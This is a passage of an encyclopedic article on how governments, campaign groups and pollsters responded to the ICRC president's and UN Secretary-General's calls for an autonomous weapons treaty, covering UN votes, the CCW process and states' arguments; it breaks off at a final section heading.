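# Reception and criticism of Mirjana Spoljaric Egger's call for an autonomous weapons treaty

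## The 2023 and 2026 appeals and the forum that had to act on them

Mirjana Spoljaric Egger is a Swiss diplomat who became president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in October 2022. On 5 October 2023 she and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated them. They wanted the negotiations finished by 2026. They renewed the call on 25 August 2026, less than three months before a conference in Geneva that had the power to open negotiations. By then 130 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The conference nevertheless ended without the "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" that the ICRC (2026) had wanted.

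Most governments have responded to the treaty proposal without naming Spoljaric, and the proposal predates her presidency. The ICRC (2021) called for internationally agreed limits on these weapons in a position dated 12 May 2021, when Peter Maurer was still its president. Criticism of the treaty she called for is therefore usually criticism of an ICRC position that she inherited and then publicly promoted with the UN Secretary-General.

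The ICRC has worked in war zones since the 1860s, and in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 states gave it the task of protecting and assisting people caught up in armed conflict. It also promotes international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which obliges fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. It is not a government or a UN agency, and its president cannot vote at the UN or compel a state to do anything. Her call carries weight because of the organisation's neutrality and record. The ICRC's *Submission on autonomous weapon systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) lists the weapons on which it helped prepare the ground for new law, including chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Diplomats who deal with weapons law expect the ICRC to raise this kind of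 alarm and to propose draft wording when it does.

### The appeal of October 2023

In *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, Guterres and Spoljaric described autonomous weapons as "weapon systems that select targets and apply force without human intervention". They asked world leaders to launch negotiations on "a new legally binding instrument" and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". The deadline was for agreeing on a text. States would still have had to ratify the treaty before it took effect, which often takes years, and it would have bound only those that did.

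The 2026 deadline came from Guterres. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, noted at the time of the joint appeal that he had set it out in July 2023, in a briefing paper titled *New Agenda for Peace*.

Guterres and Spoljaric recognised that humanitarian law already prohibits some weapons and restricts the use of all others. They argued that without a specific agreement states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply", so a new treaty would clarify the law as well as strengthen it. They also worried that a government might go to war more readily if it believed that autonomous weapons lowered the risk to its own forces and to civilians.

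They wanted the treaty to ban systems whose effects nobody can predict, and gave as their example weapons controlled by machine learning, which they called "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description is imprecise, because developers commonly freeze a trained model before installing it, and the ICRC's own legal drafting is more careful. They called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line, and said international law should prohibit machines with the power to take lives without human involvement. For every other autonomous weapon, they asked for limits on place, duration, type of target and scale of force, and for a human who can supervise the weapon and switch it off.

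The appeal called for prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest, which diplomats call a two-tier approach, although news coverage of "killer robots" can give the impression that it sought a ban on all of them. Guterres and Spoljaric mentioned three UN settings in which states had already discussed the subject, but did not choose one for the negotiations.

### The rules the ICRC proposes

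The ICRC's 2024 submission turns these requests into treaty language, beginning with the definition. An autonomous weapon system is one whose design lets it choose and attack targets "without the need for human intervention" once somebody has activated it. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or radar reflections, and it applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. It covers mines, some missile-defence systems and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and software that recommends targets to a human who then decides.

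The ICRC deliberately keeps the definition broad because it wants rules that will survive changes in technology. Meeting the definition therefore does not, by itself, make a weapon unacceptable. The prohibitions and restrictions determine what is banned or limited, and a single example can illustrate all of them.

Suppose an operator launches a loitering drone programmed with the outline, heat signature and speed of a battle tank. If the drone attacks whatever matches that profile, it is an autonomous weapon and the rules apply. If it sends back an image and the operator decides on each strike, it falls outside the definition, although the ICRC would disregard human input that does not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages targets.

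The ICRC would first ask whether the user can understand, predict and explain how the drone will function in any normal or expected circumstances, and above all what will trigger it. The user must also be able to predict and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. A tank-hunting drone might pass if it has a fixed target profile, known sensors and honest testing against tractors and buses. If the manufacturer installs software that keeps learning during the flight, the drone may attack in circumstances the user did not foresee, and the ICRC would prohibit it. The same objection applies to opaque systems whose output nobody can explain, and it may apply to swarms, because drones together can behave in ways that no single one does. The prohibition covers development, production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use.

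The ICRC would ban the same drone, however accurate, if its target profile were a human body instead of a tank. Its proposed rule covers any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The practical reason for the ban is that a soldier who is a lawful target at launch may be wounded or surrendering by the time the drone arrives, and attacking that soldier would then be unlawful. The ethical reason is that, in the ICRC's view, killing by machine process undermines both the dignity of the person killed and the moral agency of the person who used the weapon. The ban would not cover the tank-hunting version, even though its strike may well kill the crew, because its target profile describes a vehicle.

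A drone that clears both prohibitions could, under the ICRC's proposal, attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Ordinary law also allows attacks on civilian objects that an enemy has put to military use, but these, unlike a tank, can lose their military character. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. The operator would also have to limit the area, duration and number of strikes, keep the drone away from concentrations of civilians and, as far as feasible, be able to supervise it and call it off. A drone that cannot be recalled would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a back-up that permanently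 disables it.

By August 2026, the draft before states prohibited weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and it set out requirements for human judgement and control in some detail. It did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer included the restriction to inherently military objects that had appeared in earlier versions. In its working paper, the ICRC asked states to add both, while calling the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027. Its proposed sentence on targeting people was also narrower than its 2024 wording, because it would outlaw developing and using such weapons but did not mention producing, stockpiling or transferring them. The ICRC evidently preferred starting negotiations on an incomplete text to holding out for its full list. Several governments object to the rules themselves, for reasons that are part of the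 wider debate over a treaty.

### What the renewal changed

When Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, they again called for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". They also repeated, with more alarm, their 2023 warning about a moral line the world must not cross, saying that the world was now "dangerously close" to crossing it.

The main addition in the 2026 appeal was a reference to the November conference in Geneva, which they described as offering "the clearest path available" for states to move to negotiations. They also argued that the gap between technology and regulation had widened since 2023, and they credited states with real progress towards a shared understanding of "the human judgment and control required". In 2023 they had written only of human control. The longer phrase also appears in the states' own draft, so the renewed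 appeal was partly in language that diplomats had already worked out among themselves.

The renewal omits a definition, an example of an unpredictable system and a list of restrictions. It calls the autonomous targeting of humans a moral red line but, unlike the 2023 text, does not say that international law should prohibit it. Some of these omissions are easy to explain, since by August 2026 a detailed draft existed and a short public statement had less need to describe a treaty. But the renewal also retreats from the original timetable. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric had urged states to "conclude such negotiations by 2026", whereas the renewal says "Negotiations must begin now" and sets no end date.

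The Associated Press (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, noted that the appeal stopped short of a blanket ban and that the two organisations had not confirmed any battlefield use of such weapons. The second point seems to conflict with the ICRC's June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, which calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". Much of the tension comes from the broad definition, which includes mines and automatic missile defences that armies have used for decades. The uncertainty concerns newer and more mobile systems. In a speech at a 2024 conference in Vienna, published by the ICRC (2024), Spoljaric acknowledged that allegations of use in current conflicts were "difficult to verify definitively", but said they pointed to more complex technology and wider operation. She took this as a reason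 to act fast, though a sceptic could as easily take it as a reason to wait for better evidence.

Spoljaric appealed to states again on 12 November 2026, four days before the Geneva conference opened. In a statement released that day, she urged them to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines" (ICRC, 2026). She had explained her reasoning more fully to UN consultations on 12 May 2025, in remarks on the ICRC website. She said that clarifying humanitarian law was only part of the task, because humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions "whatever the context", and she asked what would follow if armed groups acquired these weapons or police forces used them. She argued that letting the technology develop unchecked means accepting a world in which machines choose who lives and who dies. That argument applies well beyond war, and it would hold even if the machines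 made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

### The CCW and the General Assembly

The Geneva conference was the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW is a framework treaty whose specific rules are in protocols. Each protocol covers a particular kind of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, prohibits blinding laser weapons. The ICRC often cites it because states agreed to it before such lasers were in wide use.

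Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has handled autonomous weapons within the CCW. Despite the name, its participants are government delegations. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired its latest phase from 2024 to 2026 and kept a "rolling text", a working draft that he revised as discussions went on. He also consulted observers. These include states outside the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). The ICRC can speak and submit drafts in the group, but it cannot approve or block anything.

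Guterres and Spoljaric timed their renewed appeal to the CCW's calendar, issuing it six days before the group's last session. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, skipped its general debate and set that session for 31 August to 4 September 2026, with the Review Conference to follow on 16 November.

For the CCW to produce a new protocol, the experts first agree on a report. The Review Conference, or another meeting of the parties, then adopts a mandate, which sets out what negotiators must produce and by when. Negotiators settle a text, the parties adopt it, and each state decides whether to join. Every step before that last one requires consensus, which means that a decision passes only if no party objects. A delegation with doubts can stay silent, but one determined objector can stop a report, a mandate or a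 finished text. An unwilling state can therefore decline to join a protocol and also prevent other states from making one under the CCW. Defenders of the rule value it because the major military powers at least tolerate whatever is adopted.

In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, all 193 member states have a seat and a majority can pass a resolution, so no single state can block one. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly then votes on those the committee has approved. Resolutions on disarmament are non-binding recommendations. The Assembly can also ask for reports and hold consultations; the ICRC wrote its 2024 submission because an Assembly resolution had asked the Secretary-General to collect views. Human Rights Watch prefers the Assembly as a more inclusive forum, with more room to discuss ethical questions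 and the effects on international security.

An Assembly majority can also convene treaty negotiations. It did so for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. In its June 2026 paper, the ICRC asked states to affirm in a First Committee resolution that negotiations were urgent, and to launch them at the Review Conference.

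## How states voted and what the public told pollsters

On 29 October 2026, nine weeks after Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, the First Committee urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. States had passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in each of the three previous years, but this was the first time they had asked outright for negotiations. They did not say the instrument had to be binding.

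### The votes from 2023 to 2026

Austria led the first of these resolutions in 2023 and tabled the 2025 one with 30 co-sponsors. States vote on each resolution twice, first in the committee and then in the full Assembly, usually a few weeks later.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes, as a share of states taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% |
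| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 91% |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91% |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 90% |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 93% |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | 92% |

Changes in the number of yes votes mostly reflect which states took part. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, traced the increase from 161 to 166 in 2024 to yes votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada in the second round. In every vote, between 90 and 93 per cent of participating states have voted yes.

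The content of the resolutions changed a good deal more. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry, and to report on them. In 2024 they created a new UN forum for discussion, which Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed as a spur to treaty negotiations. Spoljaric addressed this forum, the New York consultations, in May 2025. Only 96 states attended, although 166 had voted for the resolution that set it up.

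The 2025 resolution called on CCW parties to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged states to hold further exchanges but did not provide for another round of consultations in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the result "extremely disappointing" because most governments already wanted to launch negotiations on a binding treaty and the text did not say so. A year later, the committee dropped the word "future" and asked the CCW to move to negotiations.

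In three years, the sponsors went from requesting a report to requesting a negotiation, and they lost almost no supporters except the United States. Keeping those votes is better evidence of support than the size of any one majority, since governments find it easy to vote for a report.

None of these votes was on the joint appeal. The closest were in November 2023, less than four weeks after Guterres and Spoljaric issued it, when the committee voted separately on parts of the resolution. One paragraph recognised Guterres's efforts on the subject in *New Agenda for Peace*, the paper containing his 2026 deadline. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), 152 states voted to keep that paragraph, none voted against it and 13 abstained. Another paragraph, acknowledging the contributions of the ICRC and others, also received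 152 votes in favour and none against. Neither paragraph committed anyone to the deadline or to a treaty.

### The United States and India

The United States was one of the 164 states that voted yes in 2023, but its delegate told the committee that "the time is not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument" (United Nations, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023). She said her government backed the resolution because the Secretary-General's report could help the CCW's expert group, and that it would not support a parallel process elsewhere.

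In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. By December 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi had joined them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted no again in October 2026.

The American vote changed more than the American view of a treaty did. In 2023 the United States could support a request for a report without moving towards negotiations, but the 2025 resolution explicitly pointed to negotiations. The 2025 vote also should not be read as a judgement on autonomous weapons alone, because on the same day in December the United States voted against resolutions on military AI, human control of nuclear command systems and preventing an arms race in space. The space resolution passed by 177 to 2.

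India moved in the other direction. In 2023 it was one of five states to vote no, with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. It also cast the only vote against a paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons, which passed by 148 to 1 with 12 abstentions. India has not voted against a resolution as a whole since. It did not abstain in December 2025 either, so it voted yes or was one of the 16 members that did not vote. India no longer openly opposes the resolutions, but this is much weaker than asking for a treaty.

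Israel and North Korea abstained in 2023 but voted no in 2025 and 2026. The Assembly's majorities have been large, but China abstained in 2023 and again in December 2025, so its votes have not clearly endorsed moving to negotiations.

### What "an instrument" commits a state to

Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed document, binding or not. In 2023 the American delegate described proposals "ranging from legally binding instruments to non-binding instruments". That November, CCW parties relied on the same ambiguity when they told their experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase Human Rights Watch (2024) quoted in its response to the first Assembly vote. A government that wanted only a political declaration could therefore vote yes in October 2026 without contradicting itself.

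A stronger reading of the 2026 text is also reasonable. The CCW was designed to produce binding protocols, and negotiating is a more serious step than discussing. The United States and Russia evidently saw a difference, because both voted no even though they prefer voluntary guidelines, which the words "an instrument" would allow. Russia's opposition is especially telling because in 2023 it had objected that the resolution would move the subject out of the CCW, whereas in 2026 the committee asked the CCW itself to negotiate.

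The vote is good evidence that 163 governments were prepared to see negotiations begin, but it gives little indication of how many would accept a ban on particular weapons or sign a treaty containing one.

### Why the counts of supporters differ

Stricter measures show less government support. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement to the CCW's experts on behalf of 42 states that were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the draft text. Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists 39 parties to the CCW and three observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. The signatories included countries with significant armed forces, such as France, Germany and Pakistan, but India, China, Britain and the United States did not sign.

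A year later, 76 states had expressed support for moving to negotiations, according to a Stop Killer Robots count that Human Rights Watch reported after the experts' last session. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its membership. Human Rights Watch called this the strongest political momentum yet for a CCW treaty process. That share would have been enough to start negotiations by majority vote, but the CCW does not make decisions that way.

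Some of the apparent jump from 42 to 76 states may come from how they were counted. The 42 had signed a single statement, while the 76 were all the states that had expressed support by September 2026. A closer comparison for the 42 is a statement of 22 October 2026, in which 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The signatories it names, Ireland, Italy, Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany, had all joined the 2025 statement too. The group grew by only eight between the two statements, but the 50 asked for something much more specific.

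Britain did not join them. It has argued in the past that existing humanitarian law is a sufficient basis for regulating these weapons.

At least 113 governments that voted yes in the First Committee on 29 October had not signed up to the timetable in the Irish-led statement of 22 October. Some may have disliked the deadline, and others may not have been asked, or not have received instructions in time. The vote was also open to all 193 UN members, including dozens outside the CCW. Those states could call on the CCW to negotiate without any obligation to take part.

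The highest figure from the Geneva conference itself came from Stop Killer Robots, which midway through counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding protocol. The coalition's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, overstates this result because the count includes states that were only "open to" a protocol. Such a government might accept a protocol that others had negotiated, or might only be avoiding an argument. The category is much more useful for estimating how many delegations would oppose a protocol than how many would work for one.

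By August 2026, the coalition had listed 130 countries as supporting a binding agreement. The CCW has fewer parties than that, so the list must include states with no say in a CCW decision. The list also does not record how many of the countries would accept the CCW as the place to negotiate, or how many would accept a 2027 deadline.

Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty, so it has an interest in high totals, and its headlines sometimes overstate support. *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) includes the United States in its total, although the US had just told the committee it did not want treaty negotiations. But the coalition published the names of the states behind its 42-state figure, and it bluntly acknowledged the weakness of the 2025 resolution when it could have claimed a victory. Its counts are usable if readers check what a state had to do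 to be included. The appropriate figure for governments that have tied their support to a concrete plan for binding rules is 50.

These totals could not settle the matter in Geneva, where a single objection can block a proposal. Opposition from arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to a watered-down agreement that left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both countries had been among the five that voted no in New York three weeks earlier, when 163 voted in favour.

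### The opinion polls

In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, published a survey by the polling company Dynata. Løvold reported that 94 per cent of those polled in Britain favoured an international treaty to "control the use of AI weapons", and that support was similarly strong in France and Germany. He gave neither the sample size nor the exact question. The question matters more here, because even a small national sample would be very unlikely to show 94 per cent support by chance if the public were evenly divided, whereas a leading question could more easily produce that result.

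The proposition, as Løvold summarised it, was also easy to agree with. "AI weapons" is broader and vaguer than "autonomous weapons", and could include software that only recommends targets. "Control" covers everything from a total ban to a reporting requirement. Support for a treaty in this general sense does not show whether respondents would still want their country to join if Russia stayed out, which is much closer to the choice their governments face.

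The institute that sponsored the poll was also campaigning for a treaty. In September it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers and UN officials at the forum urged states to open negotiations in November (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin*, 2026). The institute released the poll in the weeks before the conference. That timing is a reason to treat 94 per cent as an upper estimate of public support, though it does not make the answers false.

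An older survey found a similar but smaller majority. In late 2020, Ipsos asked adults in 28 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. About three in five were opposed, about one in five were in favour, and the rest were unsure. Ipsos ran the survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so this sponsor also had a stake in the result.

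Løvold calls the two surveys consistent, and their results do point in the same direction. The gap between roughly 60 and 94 per cent is probably due largely to differences in the questions. Someone can accept the use of autonomous weapons and still want a treaty to control them, so both opponents and supporters of the weapons could agree with the Dynata proposition. The Ipsos question is closer to the moral objection that Guterres and Spoljaric later made, but it was not about a treaty, and it predates their first appeal by almost three years.

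The Dynata survey covered three European countries: France, Germany and Britain. The French and German governments were already asking for a negotiating mandate. The British government did not join the Irish-led statement, in the same month that the institute reported near-universal support among the British public.

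## The arguments for a binding treaty and the arguments against it

In May 2024, the British government explained its reluctance by telling Guterres that it saw "no gap" in the way humanitarian law applies to autonomy in weapons, which would leave nothing for a treaty to fill. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) contains that statement and those of dozens of other governments, which the General Assembly had asked Guterres to collect. Governments have since changed in London and Washington, so some positions may have shifted.

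Fiji named Spoljaric in its submission and quoted the joint appeal in support of immediate negotiations. Switzerland, her own country, neither endorsed nor rejected the appeal, saying only that it "takes note" of it.

### The case for a treaty

Armies have used autonomy in weapons for years, but within narrow limits on where a weapon operated and for how long. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) argued that new technology is removing those limits, so that the machine rather than its operator determines where, when and against what it applies force. A warship's crew knows roughly what its missile-defence system will shoot at, but someone who releases a drone to search a district for several hours knows much less. Before the Geneva conference, the organisation's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously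 exposed".

Elizabeth Minor, head of policy at the Stop Killer Robots coalition, said in a press release (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) that any weapon that "reduces a person to a data point for killing" is unacceptable. The coalition argued in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that autonomous weapons had already reached the battlefield in Ukraine, and that states should settle their remaining differences while negotiating.

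Austria, which led the first Assembly resolution, bases much of its case on accountability. Its 2024 submission argued that nobody can transfer responsibility for force to a machine, so the people who authorise an attack must be able to explain and predict its foreseeable effects. They can do that only if they understand the weapon, have assessed where it will operate, and have limited its targets, area and running time.

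Austria hosted a conference on regulating autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, with more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. In his summary, the Austrian chair added the strategic argument that weapons built for speed may leave no time for human control, and that opposing machines could escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. He called this an "Oppenheimer Moment", after the physicist who led the work on the first atomic bomb. Only 20 states, including Austria, had associated themselves with the summary when the UN published it, so the attendance is much better evidence of interest than of agreement.

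The Vienna conference followed regional meetings in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén communiqué, the Caribbean Community issued the Port of Spain declaration, and West African states issued the Freetown communiqué. Most of the regional texts called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch.

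These governments have concerns that rarely come up in debates between military powers. Costa Rica, which has no army, fears that drug gangs would use autonomous weapons to guard shipments and attack the police. The Philippines reported that Pacific island states at its meeting in Manila were worried that autonomous submarine warfare could damage the marine life islanders depend on. Some people consider this kind of warfare relatively safe because there are few civilians underwater.

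Pakistan has a large army and a powerful rival in India, so it might give up more under a treaty than such countries, which are unlikely to build the weapons. Yet it proposed a CCW protocol under which permitted weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", the same restriction that the ICRC wants. Another group, which includes Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, had submitted a complete draft protocol in 2022. Their draft would ban weapons that cannot operate under meaningful human control and require regular reviews of the rules as technology changes.

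### The United States, Russia, India and Israel

Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, told *Newsweek* that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). India shares several of these states' arguments but is less categorical.

The United States said in 2024 that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework" of prohibitions and restrictions. It added that states have for decades used weapons that select and engage targets, such as the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, "without legal controversy". It also rejected "meaningful human control" as a standard, arguing that the aim is for a weapon to carry out its commander's intention and that a computer may perform some of the necessary functions better than a person. Pentagon policy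 accordingly calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which vary with the situation.

The Trump administration has added an objection to UN involvement. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, delivered in the First Committee in 2025, the administration said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The vote was against a resolution on military AI in general, so the statement was not a direct response to the autonomous weapons proposal. But since the administration objected to that resolution on grounds of sovereignty, it is unlikely to accept a UN-sponsored treaty limiting its weapons.

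In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia's delegate argued that humanitarian law "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for these weapons and opposed "artificial prohibitions" on developing them. In its submission to Guterres, Russia agreed that humans should have control, but said each state should choose how to exercise it. Russia would let either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" change or stop a weapon's operation, which, read literally, would allow one machine to supervise another.

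India's concerns are partly economic. It told Guterres that states should avoid the "stigmatization" of technologies that could reduce poverty, and that countries face "differing security realities". It wanted the CCW's experts to prioritize definitions, and it opposed parallel rules outside the CCW. India did not rule out an agreement on reducing risks, as long as the agreement respected national jurisdiction and existing legal obligations.

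Israel said there is "no requirement under international law that refers to human control" over weapons. It regards predictability and reliability as practical matters that may help a commander obey the law but are not rules of humanitarian law. Israel also argued that nobody can judge the legality of an autonomous weapon from its capabilities alone, because a system that would be unlawful in a crowded city might be lawful against warships in the open sea.

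### Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and China

The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* listed China, Japan and Britain, along with the four governments above, as either opposing a treaty or undecided. The governments' own statements differ more than this grouping suggests.

China supports a binding treaty, but a narrow one. It told Guterres that states should first agree on definitions and then divide the weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. It said they should consider a legal instrument to prohibit unacceptable systems, modeled on the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, and reduce the risks of acceptable ones. In a 2022 working paper, China described an unacceptable weapon as lethal, free of human intervention throughout its task, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations.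 If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, its maker could avoid the ban by adding a way to shut it down. China also insists on keeping the subject in the CCW and on deciding by consensus.

European governments disagree. France and Germany want a new CCW protocol, Finland said it could accept either a political or a legal instrument, and Britain wanted an authoritative statement of how existing law applies. Even the French and German proposals are narrower than the ICRC's, because neither would specifically ban weapons that target people. Germany defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that acts outside human control and can set its own objectives or change its mission without human validation. Few armies would want such a weapon, so Germany's prohibition would probably restrict them little. Its proposed regulations for other weapons with autonomous functions matter more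 in practice.

Japan told Guterres that the outcome should be "not legally binding provisions, but rather effective rules", with the technologically advanced states taking part. South Korea accepted that weapons incapable of complying with humanitarian law should be prohibited, but said compliance does not necessarily require human involvement. Both joined Britain, Australia, Canada and Poland in supporting American draft articles that restate existing law. Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, did not contribute to the 2024 collection, so that record does not show its position.

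### Whether existing law is enough

Almost all governments accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty argue that the law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines, which can leave a gap in accountability. Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the CCW's experts, described this view to Reuters in a March 2026 report carried by ThePrint.

Suppose a commander launches a properly tested drone against tanks, but an unforeseen error makes it destroy a bus, killing the passengers. A war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, which this commander lacked. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for such deaths, and that using autonomous weapons would therefore be unethical.

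Britain replies that states remain responsible for unlawful attacks and that commanders remain accountable for the weapons they use. The American draft articles would require a combatant to rely on autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. These standards are workable, but the commander in the example might well meet them. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states pay for serious harm even when no individual is guilty of a crime. This would require new law on compensation, which a state could support without agreeing to ban any weapon.

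Britain also relies on the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, India and Israel have not joined that protocol, although states can conduct reviews without joining. Russia, which has joined, pointed out that the article doesn't explain how to conduct a review or require states to publish the results, and concluded that a common review procedure would be futile. Supporters can cite the same omissions as a reason to adopt a treaty.

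Israel's argument about human control is correct as a description of the law, at least in the sense that no general treaty rule requires such control by name. But it also supports the case for a new rule, because governments that want human control to be a legal duty in its own right cannot get it by applying existing rules more carefully.

### Whether autonomy could protect civilians

Opponents of a treaty argue that it could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States said that weapons able to select and engage targets can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians than weapons without these features. Russia said they reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of this argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot has no fear or anger and need not protect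 itself, so it could wait for better information where a frightened soldier would shoot.

The record of air-defence systems supports part of this argument. Incoming missiles are fairly easy to recognise, and few civilian objects behave like them. But success against missiles is weak evidence that a machine could do the much harder tasks of telling a fighter from a farmer carrying a tool or noticing that a soldier is trying to surrender. A two-tier treaty would let states keep air-defence systems, so any loss of life from the treaty would depend on how well machines could do those harder tasks.

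Supporters of a treaty sometimes use weak evidence as well. Ireland cited a review of 133 biased AI systems, 44 per cent of which showed gender bias, as a warning about targeting software. Because the review covered only systems already identified as biased, it cannot show how common bias would be in weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) describes autonomous weapons as "uniquely susceptible" to cyberattack. But remotely piloted drones can also be hacked, and one military attraction of autonomy is that a drone can keep operating when an enemy jams its radio link.

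Test results could eventually narrow the disagreement about accuracy, but they cannot show whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill, so some governments would still object even if the weapons became more accurate. Egypt argued that programmers could never teach an algorithm what is ethical, even if they could teach it what is legal. The Philippines based its position on human dignity, which it called inviolable. Russia replied that principles of humanity and public conscience cannot by themselves justify restricting a weapon.

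### Whether anyone can define the weapons

China, Russia and India want more work on definitions. Their concern is reasonable, since a vague treaty could cover ordinary missiles or leave out the weapons that prompted it. Luxembourg and the Philippines reply that states can begin negotiating without an exact definition and agree on one while writing the prohibitions.

The CCW expert group (GGE on LAWS) has since provisionally agreed on a description. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The agreement was conditional on consensus about everything else, but it weakens the claim that a shared description is out of reach. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called the text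 "a good basis for negotiations, not an end in itself".

Many remaining disputes are about which existing weapons to leave out. Germany calls the Patriot "automatic" because its software follows fixed rules, and reserves "autonomous" for systems that calculate probabilities. The Philippines would exempt defensive interceptors. Russia's definition covers uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition", which could exempt loitering munitions if states classify them as ammunition. Israel and China want to keep the word "lethal", while Austria would drop it because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death.

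### Whether a treaty would bind only the scrupulous

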